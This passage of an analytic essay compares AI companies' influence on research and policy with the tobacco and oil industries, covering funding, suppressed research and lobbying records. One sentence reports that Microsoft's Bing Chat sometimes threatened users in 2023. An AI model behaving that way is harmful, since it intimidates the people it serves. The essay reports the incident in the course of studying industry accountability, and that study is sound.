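In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared every available projection that company scientists had recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. This approach avoided much of the argument about coding. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the scientists had projected 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade.

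They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no warming. The company's projections averaged about 72 percent. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent. Yet in 1999 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections were based on unproven models or sheer speculation.

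Exxon's scientists sometimes reproduced the work of outside researchers, so not all of these projections were the company's own. This weakens any claim that Exxon had secret knowledge. It matters less to the charge of deception, because Exxon's own staff had given management forecasts that agreed with the best outside science. An executive in 1985 could not have known that a forecast would prove accurate, so some doubt would have been honest then, but by 1999 the same doubt was much harder to defend.

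ExxonMobil answered that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and pointed to its 2019 court victory in New York. The judge had cleared the company of misleading investors about how it estimated the cost of future climate rules. He did not decide whether it had misled the public about climate science, and he wrote that he was not absolving it of responsibility for contributing to climate change.

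A separate leak gave evidence of coordination. In 1998 the *New York Times* obtained a plan drafted by a group that the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, had convened. The group, which included an Exxon representative, proposed to recruit and train scientists who would stress uncertainty. It defined victory as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. The plan leaves little doubt about the group's aims, though it does not prove that anyone carried it out in full.

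### Money and conviction in the climate debate

The most widely quoted funding figure comes from the sociologist Robert Brulle's *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014), which used tax records to study 91 American think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations that opposed action on climate change. Their combined income between 2003 and 2010 was just over $900 million a year, of which he could trace about $64 million to charitable foundations, most of them conservative.

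The $900 million is an upper limit on what these 91 groups could have spent on climate, and the true amount may be far lower. Many of them also work on taxes, health care, schools or defence, and tax records do not show how much of a think tank's budget goes to each subject. Press reports nevertheless described the figure as nearly a billion dollars a year spent on fighting climate action, which Brulle had not found. Even the $64 million includes general grants, which may have funded work on other subjects.

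Brulle also found that traceable grants from ExxonMobil and from foundations linked to the Koch family, owners of an oil and chemicals company, largely stopped after 2007. More money then passed through Donors Trust, a charity that lets donors give without being publicly named. He could not tell whether the same donors had switched to Donors Trust. Anyone adding up spending on AI policy will face the same difficulties.

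Money may also explain less than the tobacco comparison implies. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the role of a few American physicists in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone hole and climate. Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer had both worked with the tobacco industry before they disputed climate science. But the historians attributed much of the physicists' behaviour to anti-communism. In their account, the physicists saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism and resisted the science that seemed to justify it.

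Most reviewers praised the book. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann accepted many of its facts but called it black and white, and objected that it treats policy as following naturally once the public understands the science. A reviewer in *The Economist* thought it did not explain why governments so often acted on environmental dangers despite the doubters. Nicolas Nierenberg and two colleagues disputed the historians' account of a 1983 climate report that his father William, another of the physicists, had overseen.

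Grundmann's objection is the most important one for AI. Governments did act on acid rain and the ozone layer, so organised doubt does not always win. When they fail to act, cost and political conflict may be enough to explain the delay. The physicists' motives are a separate problem, because people who believe in a cause can help an industry a great deal without hiding anything, and their private letters would match their public statements.

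### Setting AI beside tobacco and oil

The tobacco case was provable because the companies knew of evidence against their position, denied it in public, and worked through groups that looked more independent than they were, and because scientists reached a consensus against them. Most of these four features are also present in the oil case, but AI differs on each.

No archive comparable to those of the tobacco and oil companies exists for AI. The closest so far is a set of emails from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and those mostly concern who would control the company. In one from May 2015, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. A few months earlier, he had written on his public blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the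 greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His private and public views seem to have agreed then, but that doesn't show what people at OpenAI or other companies believe now.

The lack of a comparable archive from the AI industry is weak evidence either way. The Brown & Williamson files leaked forty years after the Plaza Hotel meeting, and anyone who looked for proof in 1970 would have found very little. But the same reasoning could justify suspecting any industry of anything, so it doesn't support the charge against the AI industry either.

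**Public denial.** In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No cigarette company did anything like this in the 1950s. Some critics argue that AI companies have reversed the tobacco method and use alarm for their own ends. Other companies and investors dismiss the warnings, so each firm has to be compared with the tobacco companies separately.

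A firm that warns the public may still downplay a danger elsewhere. Exxon published accurate papers for scientists while running newspaper opinion pieces that expressed doubt about climate change, and an AI company could likewise be frank in technical reports and more reassuring to legislators or customers. Researchers could test for this now, without leaked documents, by collecting one company's technical reports, testimony, lobbying letters and advertisements from the same period and coding how the company describes the same risk to each audience. They would need to keep each company's statements separate to avoid the fault that Swarup identified.

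After 1964, a cigarette maker who claimed that experts still disagreed about smoking was misrepresenting them. A company that says experts disagree about catastrophic risk from AI is correct, even if its motive is just as self-serving, so critics can't refute it by citing the scientific literature. The tobacco comparison fits some present harms better, because a company that denied a well-replicated finding of bias in its product would be open to the same criticism as the cigarette makers.

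Kessler's finding about the 1950s suggests that a scientific consensus helps to prove deception but isn't essential. For the years before 1964, she needed a gap between what the companies accepted internally and what they said publicly. For catastrophic risk, where consensus may not come in time, that gap is probably the only thing that could prove deception.

The AI industry has trade associations, and companies and investors fund think tanks and political committees. This is ordinary politics, and safety advocates have funders too. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee was different because companies presented it as an independent search for the truth while a public relations firm helped run it. To call a think tank a front for AI companies, a critic would have to show that the funder controls what the think tank publishes or that the think tank hides who funds it. A shared opinion and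 a donation are not enough, since donors tend to support people who already agree with them.

Using tobacco and oil as the standard of comparison also introduces selection bias. Historians study these archives because they contain damning material, and courts opened the tobacco files because the industry was already under suspicion. Companies whose private and public views matched seldom end up in such collections. Brandt cautions that tobacco's dealings with science were not necessarily typical of industry. The two cases prove that large companies can mislead the public for decades, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

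### Documents that would change the picture

The most telling document would be an internal risk assessment that a company's leaders accepted and then contradicted in public. Suppose a developer's safety team concluded that a model could probably help a novice make a biological weapon, the chief executive approved the finding, and the company told legislators the same month that it had seen no sign of such a danger. That would closely match the tobacco case, even if the team later turned out to be wrong.

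A single worried email would prove much less. A company with thousands of employees will have some who think its product is dangerous and some who think the fears are silly, so a reader with all their messages could find support for either story. The important questions are who wrote a document, whether the leadership accepted it, and what the company was saying publicly at the time.

Test records could be almost as revealing, since a full list of a company's evaluations would show whether it had published only the reassuring ones.

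Planning documents would help show motive. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 strategy paper, written for a large British tobacco company, which showed that the companies knew voluntary agreements did not work. They promoted these agreements anyway, to prevent binding rules and gain credibility with governments. A similar paper about voluntary AI safety commitments would be strong evidence, and so would a contract that let a funder approve a think tank's conclusions.

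Internal files could also show that executives exaggerated the risk in public, for example if they had written that they thought the danger of extinction was negligible but useful for attracting investors or burdening smaller rivals. If a full archive showed that leaders' private views largely matched their public ones, both accusations of deceit would be much weaker, although those leaders could still be wrong about the risk.

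## Who pays for AI research and think tanks

AI companies keep most of their internal files private, but outsiders can trace some of their money through grants listed on professors' websites, acknowledgments in papers, and American charities' tax returns. These records can establish that a company paid someone, but most published counts of industry funding do not try to determine whether the payment changed that person's conclusions.

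### How much of the research belongs to industry

Companies now build nearly all of the leading AI systems. They made 11 percent of the largest models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford HAI, puts their share of notable models in 2025 above 90 percent. Universities lack the people and the computers to compete. Almost 70 percent of North American AI PhD graduates went to industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004.

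Industry's share of published research depends heavily on the measure. Papers with at least one company co-author made up 22 percent of the presentations at leading AI conferences in 2000 and 38 percent in 2020. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, instead counted the funders that researchers thanked in about 49,800 papers from ten top conferences. By that count, companies funded 4 percent of papers in 2016, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022, while public and non-profit bodies funded about half. Company employees probably seldom thank their own employer for a salary, so the second method misses much in-house work. Both figures for 2020 are defensible, so advocates can cite either 38 or 11 percent, whichever suits their argument.

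Between 2018 and 2022, 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of unfunded papers. The difference may be due to better equipment, stronger researchers or famous names, but citation counts cannot separate these explanations.

More recently, industry's share of conference papers has fallen. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) traces the decline at five conferences between 2014 and 2024. It also reports that from 2018, industry-affiliated papers documented their methods more fully than academic ones did. But a smaller share of papers need not mean less influence. Gnewuch and Ruas note that OpenAI and some other developers publish mostly through their own channels. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training time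 of several of their most resource-intensive systems. Companies seem to be publishing less of their knowledge as they come to know more about AI than anyone else.

Most of these papers are about making systems work better, so industry's share of them is only indirect evidence about how researchers treat risk. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a reading of 100 prominent AI papers that found only two percent mentioned any possible harm from the technology. Culture may matter as much as money, since researchers who enjoy building things may neglect the dangers without any company's encouragement.

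### Company money in universities

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure companies' reach into universities. It takes its name from Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla listed the 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, then searched their websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

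| Professors | Company grant or award | None | Unknown | Share of known cases | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |

The unknown cases are professors whose websites gave too little information. If none of them had company grants, the share for all computer science professors would be 29 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 73 percent. A wider definition, which also counts funding during graduate study and any past job, consultancy or internship, raises the share to 84 percent of known cases, and to 32 out of 33 among those who had written on ethics.

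Direct grants were as common among professors who had published on ethics as among AI professors in general. This gives little support to the idea that companies were singling out ethicists, although a grant to an ethicist may matter more. Abdalla and Abdalla worry that professors who need grants will shape their questions to suit the funder, but they do not claim that the companies intended to influence anyone. They also warn that four elite universities cannot represent universities in general.

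Later accounts have dropped some of these qualifications. Hiscott writes that 97 percent of the ethics faculty had taken money from or worked for large technology companies, without mentioning that the status of a third of that group was unknown. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a finding that 59 percent of papers on AI's social implications in top AI journals had an author with such ties. The original finding covered 17 opinion pieces in *Nature* and *Science*, ten of which had such an author.

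The Grey Hoodie paper also reports that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, once cited a Google-funded paper when writing to Congress without mentioning who had paid for it. The example came from the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, and Google objected that its rival Oracle funded the group. Oracle's motive was a good reason to check the claim, but it did not make it false.

Sponsorship of conferences is easier to document than its effects. Google sponsored the main conference on fairness in computing, now called FAccT, in each of its first three years. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes large technology companies as major sponsors of FAccT and of a second conference on AI and ethics. Sponsorship has not kept harsh critics of these companies off the programme, however. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which accuses them of capturing governments,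 appeared at FAccT, and the Grey Hoodie paper appeared at the other conference.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful count for research on social media. It examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals, and searched public records for each author's funding from, employment by or collaboration with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. In 49 percent of the articles, at least one author had a tie recent enough to fall within the journal's disclosure period. A reader could have found a tie from the article itself in only 20 percent.

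Only 21 percent of the 1,210 authors had industry ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of company support. Academic editors with ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor. The estimate that four in five articles had an industry tie is less certain, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who had agreed to be named. The most common tie was earlier collaboration with company staff, which need not involve payment.

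Company ties were especially common in research on people who share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms behave. They were about as common in research on mental health and political behaviour as in the whole sample. The pattern fits the worry that companies steer attention towards their users, but it would also arise if companies found studies of people who share misinformation more useful, or if academics needed their help to do such studies.

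### Research that companies keep back

Firms can skew the research record in ways other than funding outsiders. A 2025 paper by Bak-Coleman and colleagues describes several, starting with withholding unwelcome findings. Four Meta employees alleged that the company had hidden research on risks to children using its virtual reality products, and gave Congress documents to support the claim. They also alleged that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect certain data. Meta responded that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

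A company can also publish a study whose design makes a bad result unlikely. X, then called Twitter, reported that notes written by users to correct false posts reduced sharing, but it counted sharing only after a note had appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened. During a joint study with academics of the 2020 American election, Meta was running 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the published papers did not disclose at the time. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, but that did not prevent this. AI may have a similar case. Hiscott cites reports that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model for a public ranking and released a different one.

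The clearest dispute so far over suppressed AI research involves Google. In December 2020 the company parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after asking her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove her name from it. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Abdalla and Abdalla quote leaked documents from about the same time in which Google's scientists were told to "strike a positive tone" when writing about some subjects. Gebru's paper still came out in 2021 and became one of the most widely read criticisms of large language models. Outsiders tend to learn of suppression when it fails, so it is hard to tell from the known cases how often it succeeds.

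In December 2025 *WIRED* reported, citing four unnamed people, that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's possible economic damage, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. One of those who left was Tom Cunningham, in September. According to *WIRED*, he described in his parting message a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems, and OpenAI disputed that it was narrowing its economic research.

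The departures and the disagreement are well supported, but nobody has produced a finished study that OpenAI refused to release. In the month Cunningham left, OpenAI published a comparison of AI systems with professionals in 44 occupations, in which the best systems nearly matched the professionals' work. A company determined to hide the threat to jobs would probably not have published that. The weaker claim, that research staff felt pressure to help with public relations, is plausible on this evidence.

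### When asking for evidence delays action

If companies hold much of the evidence, requiring governments to wait for evidence favours the companies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue this at length in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that policy needs evidence but object to a standard of proof so high that certain dangers never meet it.

In their view, the existing evidence tends to understate the risks, partly because firms choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also harder to measure. Researchers can easily catch a chatbot insulting an ethnic group but may miss the subtler associations it makes. And there is no data on an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine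 successful missions before it exploded.

Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, as a ban on an ingredient limits a food company. Process rules govern how developers do their work, like the requirement to print nutrition facts. Ignorance can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but Casper and colleagues think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process rules, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

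Without such duties, they argue, firms have an incentive to avoid writing dangers down. They quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help an opposing lawyer. If AI companies follow such advice, their archives could later contain few damaging memos even if employees discussed the dangers freely in person.

They also give readers a puzzle made of three calls for more evidence with the subjects blanked out. One came from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one from Fred Singer on climate in 1990, and one from members of Congress opposing a California AI bill in 2024. The three are hard to tell apart, which is a good warning but a poor argument, since people who were right to ask for more evidence would have used the same words, and the puzzle includes no such cases.

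Their example of a conflict of interest is *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. Five of the 17 had company roles that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together AI. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had other affiliations, but the note did not name them. The omission was a fault because readers in a legislature deserved to know about these roles.

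It is weaker evidence that industry shaped the article's content. Twelve authors were not on the list, and the article asked for more transparency from developers and better monitoring of harm after release, both of which would somewhat burden the five authors' companies. Casper and colleagues also thank Bommasani for discussions. A year later in *Science*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy must also help to generate evidence, and that disagreement among experts could prompt policy makers to speed this up. All five authors with company roles signed that article too. By then the two camps differed mainly over how much to require before the evidence is available.

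The best reply to Casper and his colleagues is that rules written in ignorance may not work as intended. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to first establish the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner nothing that a search engine would not, a rule aimed at chatbots imposes a burden and prevents nothing. Casado's firm invests in AI companies, but the argument does not depend on that. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which defends a duty to regulate, quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who thinks regulation for existential risk would get in the way of "extraordinary benefits". It also reports the related argument that regulators should wait until they know more.

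Process rules can also go wrong. Many proposals apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which Casper and colleagues concede can be a poor guide to danger. Such a threshold could cover a large, harmless weather model and miss a small one designed to find toxins. They think such a mistake would result in a little unnecessary paperwork. But they also cite research showing that many tests of AI safety mostly measure how capable a system is. A law requiring companies to report those tests could falsely reassure officials, and legislatures are slow to correct statutes.

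The claim that process rules have almost no downside is too strong, especially for all 15 together. But the case for waiting has a worse problem, because it assumes that knowledge will accumulate in the meantime. Its supporters need to explain who will collect that knowledge and how it will reach regulators if companies can keep their results private. It is hard to accuse people of stalling when they ask for evidence and support rules that would produce it. Asking for evidence while opposing those rules is much closer to what the tobacco companies did.

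### Donors to the opponents of AI rules

In the United States, a charity's annual tax return is public, but the public copy usually omits the names of its donors. Private foundations must list the grants they make, while companies that give directly do not have to. Any tally of funding will therefore tend to understate corporate money.

Some companies voluntarily disclose part of their funding. Google publishes a list of outside groups to which it gives substantial support, but not the amounts. The list has included the Cato Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which generally oppose new regulation, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which often asks for stronger privacy rules. The list doesn't show whether Google funds groups that disagree with one another to buy goodwill across the spectrum or because it values their research.

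Occasionally a tax return shows that a group had a single sponsor. In 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that the American Edge Project, which campaigned against new antitrust laws for technology companies, had started with $4 million, all from Facebook. This is closer to the tobacco companies' methods than an ordinary donation is, because the group presented itself as a broad coalition. However, its campaign then was about antitrust, and the case does not prove that think tanks opposing AI safety laws work the same way.

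Ideological donors also fund think tanks. Foundations linked to the Koch family have long supported the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, where scholars criticised California's 2024 bill on advanced AI. The Kochs were paying for arguments against regulation decades before anyone proposed an AI law, so their support would probably have led to similar criticism even without money from AI companies.

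Nobody can add these sources into a reliable total for spending against AI rules, just as Robert Brulle could not for climate. The records do indicate that technology companies fund several prominent opponents of regulation, and that those groups also have other patrons who share their views. Election donations are much easier to trace because campaign law requires disclosure.

### Donors to safety advocates

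Funding for groups that warn about AI risk is easier to trace than industry money and comes from fewer people. The largest donor has long been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, received cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. Few think tanks on any subject receive gifts that large, so safety advocates also have substantial funding.

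*Politico* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told the outlet that the fellows would turn Washington's attention from present harms to extinction, and that the resulting rules might benefit the leading AI companies. Horizon and Open Philanthropy rejected that account. Two months later, *Politico* described a separate group of congressional AI fellows, chosen by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose backers included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia. Neither report established that a fellow had changed a bill to please a donor.

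Open Philanthropy also had ties to AI companies. In 2017 it pledged $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. These interests deserve the same scrutiny as those of Casado's firm. They could be a reason to support or oppose a strict law, which could hurt Anthropic's rivals but would also bind Anthropic.

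AI companies pay for safety research as well. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers. Tobacco companies also paid for independent research, and the comparison depends on which research gets funded. Lawyers at the tobacco industry's research council turned down proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking, according to Abdalla and Abdalla. To support a similar charge against the AI fund, critics would need to find proposals it had rejected because they acknowledged the dangers of AI.

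### What a funding link can show

A payment proves a relationship and a possible motive, but donors often support people who already agree with them. Researchers could learn more about whether funding changes conclusions by checking what a scholar wrote before the first grant, and by comparing funded and unfunded studies of the same question, as medical researchers have done with drug trials. None of the counts of AI researchers described here recorded what the papers concluded about risk, so they cannot establish that company money made those conclusions milder.

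How much a funding link should worry a reader also depends on whether the reader can check the funded person's claim. If a think tank claims that a bill's threshold would catch harmless models, anyone can read the bill and check. Readers can check the argument about delay in *Smokescreen* in a similar way, even though it appeared in AI Frontiers, an outlet run by the Center for AI Safety, which has received Open Philanthropy grants. But when a company says its unreleased model passed every safety test, the reader has to trust whoever ran the tests and whoever chose which results to publish.

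## Lobbying and election spending records

American law requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying the federal government, and election committees to report their spending and most of their donors. These records are more complete than those for think tanks. They help with the first test for a reverse failure, which is whether one side has far more money or access to officials. However, lobbying reports rarely show which side a payment supports.

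### What a lobbying report leaves out

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company that employs its own lobbyists files a report every quarter. The report gives the company's total lobbying expenses, lists the subjects and bills the lobbyists discussed, and names the lobbyists and the government bodies they contacted. It does not break the total down by subject, name the officials contacted, or state whether the company supported or opposed a bill.

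Amazon reported spending $4.38 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quiver Quantitative (2026), a site that tracks these filings. The subjects included cloud computing, drones, air cargo and job training. The report does not show how much of the money went to lobbying on AI or AI safety.

The lack of a stated position in lobbying reports matters even more than the lack of a breakdown. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) accuses Meta of trying to add legal immunity to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have ended thousands of lawsuits over harm to children. Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics, so it is a partisan source. If the accusation is true, Meta's report would look much like that of a company that wanted the bill passed unchanged, because both would just list the bill.

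A dispute in Illinois shows the same problem with AI companies on both sides. Munis (2026), in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, describes two competing state bills. OpenAI backed one that would shield developers of the most advanced AI from liability for certain disasters, including some that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people. Anthropic backed the other, which would require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more. A report in the federal style would have listed both companies under AI legislation. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) sensibly recommends reading a company's public positions and the documents on each bill to find out what it wanted.

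The federal reports also omit lobbying of state governments, most advertising and public relations, and advice from people who do not have to register as lobbyists. For example, the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners helps TurbineOne, a defence company, with its messaging on AI but has not registered to lobby for it, so its fees for that work are not public.

Companies can also choose between definitions of lobbying. Nvidia uses one from the tax code, which covers state bills and appeals to the public, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Their totals are therefore not strictly comparable.

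For the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Those figures add up to $5.79 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put the combined figure at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, but those affect what each company reports and cannot change the sum of the reports. POGO may have added the reports that outside lobbying firms file for the same clients. This would count some of the money twice, because a company's own total should already include what it pays such firms.

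### Spending by quarter

The table gives federal lobbying expenses in millions of dollars. Most of the figures come from the news outlet Axios's quarterly counts of lobbying filings, starting with *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz, in the last row, registers as a16z.

| Company | 2025 Q1 | 2025 Q2 | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | 2026 Q3 |
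|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | about 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.36 | – |
| Google (Alphabet) | about 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.57 | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | 2.0 | 2.4 | about 2.4 | 2.69 | – |
| Nvidia | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.9 | 1.4 | – | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| OpenAI | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1.53 |
| Anthropic | 0.36 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
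| a16z | 0.65 | 0.79 | 1.3 | – | 0.66 | – | – |

A dash marks a quarter missing from the published counts. "About" marks a figure calculated from a yearly total or a percentage change. The yearly totals for Amazon and Alphabet come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), and the percentage change for Microsoft comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), which cites a count by CNBC. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, so its missing figures would probably not change the order.

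Google's row understates its parent company's spending because Alphabet also files through other subsidiaries. Issue One puts Alphabet's total for the second quarter of 2026 at $5.3 million, compared with $3.57 million for Google alone. The a16z figure for early 2026 comes from the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks links between business and government, and covers only the firm's own report. a16z paid another $120,000 that quarter to an outside firm, Miller Strategies.

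Meta spent the most on lobbying in every quarter. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that it led the large technology companies again in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI all set records that quarter, yet together they spent slightly less than Meta. But Meta has many reasons to lobby besides AI. *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (Axios, 2025) lists content moderation, digital taxes, privacy and copyright among the largest companies' concerns. Meta was already spending far more than OpenAI or Anthropic before AI rules became a major subject in Congress.

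Lobbying spending has grown much faster at the newer companies. Anthropic's quarterly spending rose almost sixfold between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's nearly tripled. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reports that both companies' spending dipped slightly at the end of 2025.

Anthropic publicly supports some AI regulation, but much of its lobbying money probably went toward protecting its own business. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports the increase in spending alongside Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable military uses of its models, and the company listed defence procurement as a subject in its lobbying reports. In the next quarter, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and its models went offline while it negotiated. Its lobbyists worked on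 AI safety standards in those months, but also on export controls, government contracts and health care, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

OpenAI's lobbying subjects are just as hard to assign to a side. In the third quarter of 2026, it lobbied on protection from antitrust law for competitors that share information. Such protection could let companies warn one another about a dangerous flaw, but it could also make it easier for them to limit competition. The lobbying report would be worded the same in either case.

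### Totals for AI as a subject

Some analysts measure lobbying by subject, counting every client that pays for AI lobbying. Lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That included a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier.

That total includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out some AI lobbying. If a hospital company pays a lobbying firm $50,000 to work on taxes, drug prices and AI, the full $50,000 enters the total because the report does not split the fee. Bloomberg Government also searched for broad terms such as robotics, self-driving cars and smart glasses. But it left out the companies' own reports, so the total excludes the salaries of Meta's staff lobbyists. The growth in the total is more informative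 than its size, though part of that growth may only reflect how often AI now comes up in other work. One lobbyist told Bloomberg Government that every client has AI embedded now.

The $130 million comes from more than one side. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 and wants stronger copyright protection against AI developers. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Both groups want stricter rules on payment for music and writing, but their lobbying has little to do with how dangerous AI is.

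Counts of lobbyists have similar limits. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI paid for 307 federal lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026. Issue One's next count found 324, or about three for every five members of Congress. Some of these lobbyists worked for firms that served several of the six companies, and many would have spent their time on subjects other than AI.

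In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups critical of corporate lobbying, counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists for the digital industry in Brussels, up from 699 in 2023. That is more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. The count covers the whole digital industry, so it is not directly comparable to the American figure for six companies.

### The two election networks

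Election spending is easier to sort because donors have organised two rival networks around AI regulation. Both work mainly through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and wants light national rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. Its main donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that the two investors had each given $12.5 million by the end of January. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that they had added another $25 million by April. Brockman contributed $25 million.

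Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First, which wants stricter rules. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to the group's non-profit arm in February 2026. NDTV Profit also names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the group's funders.

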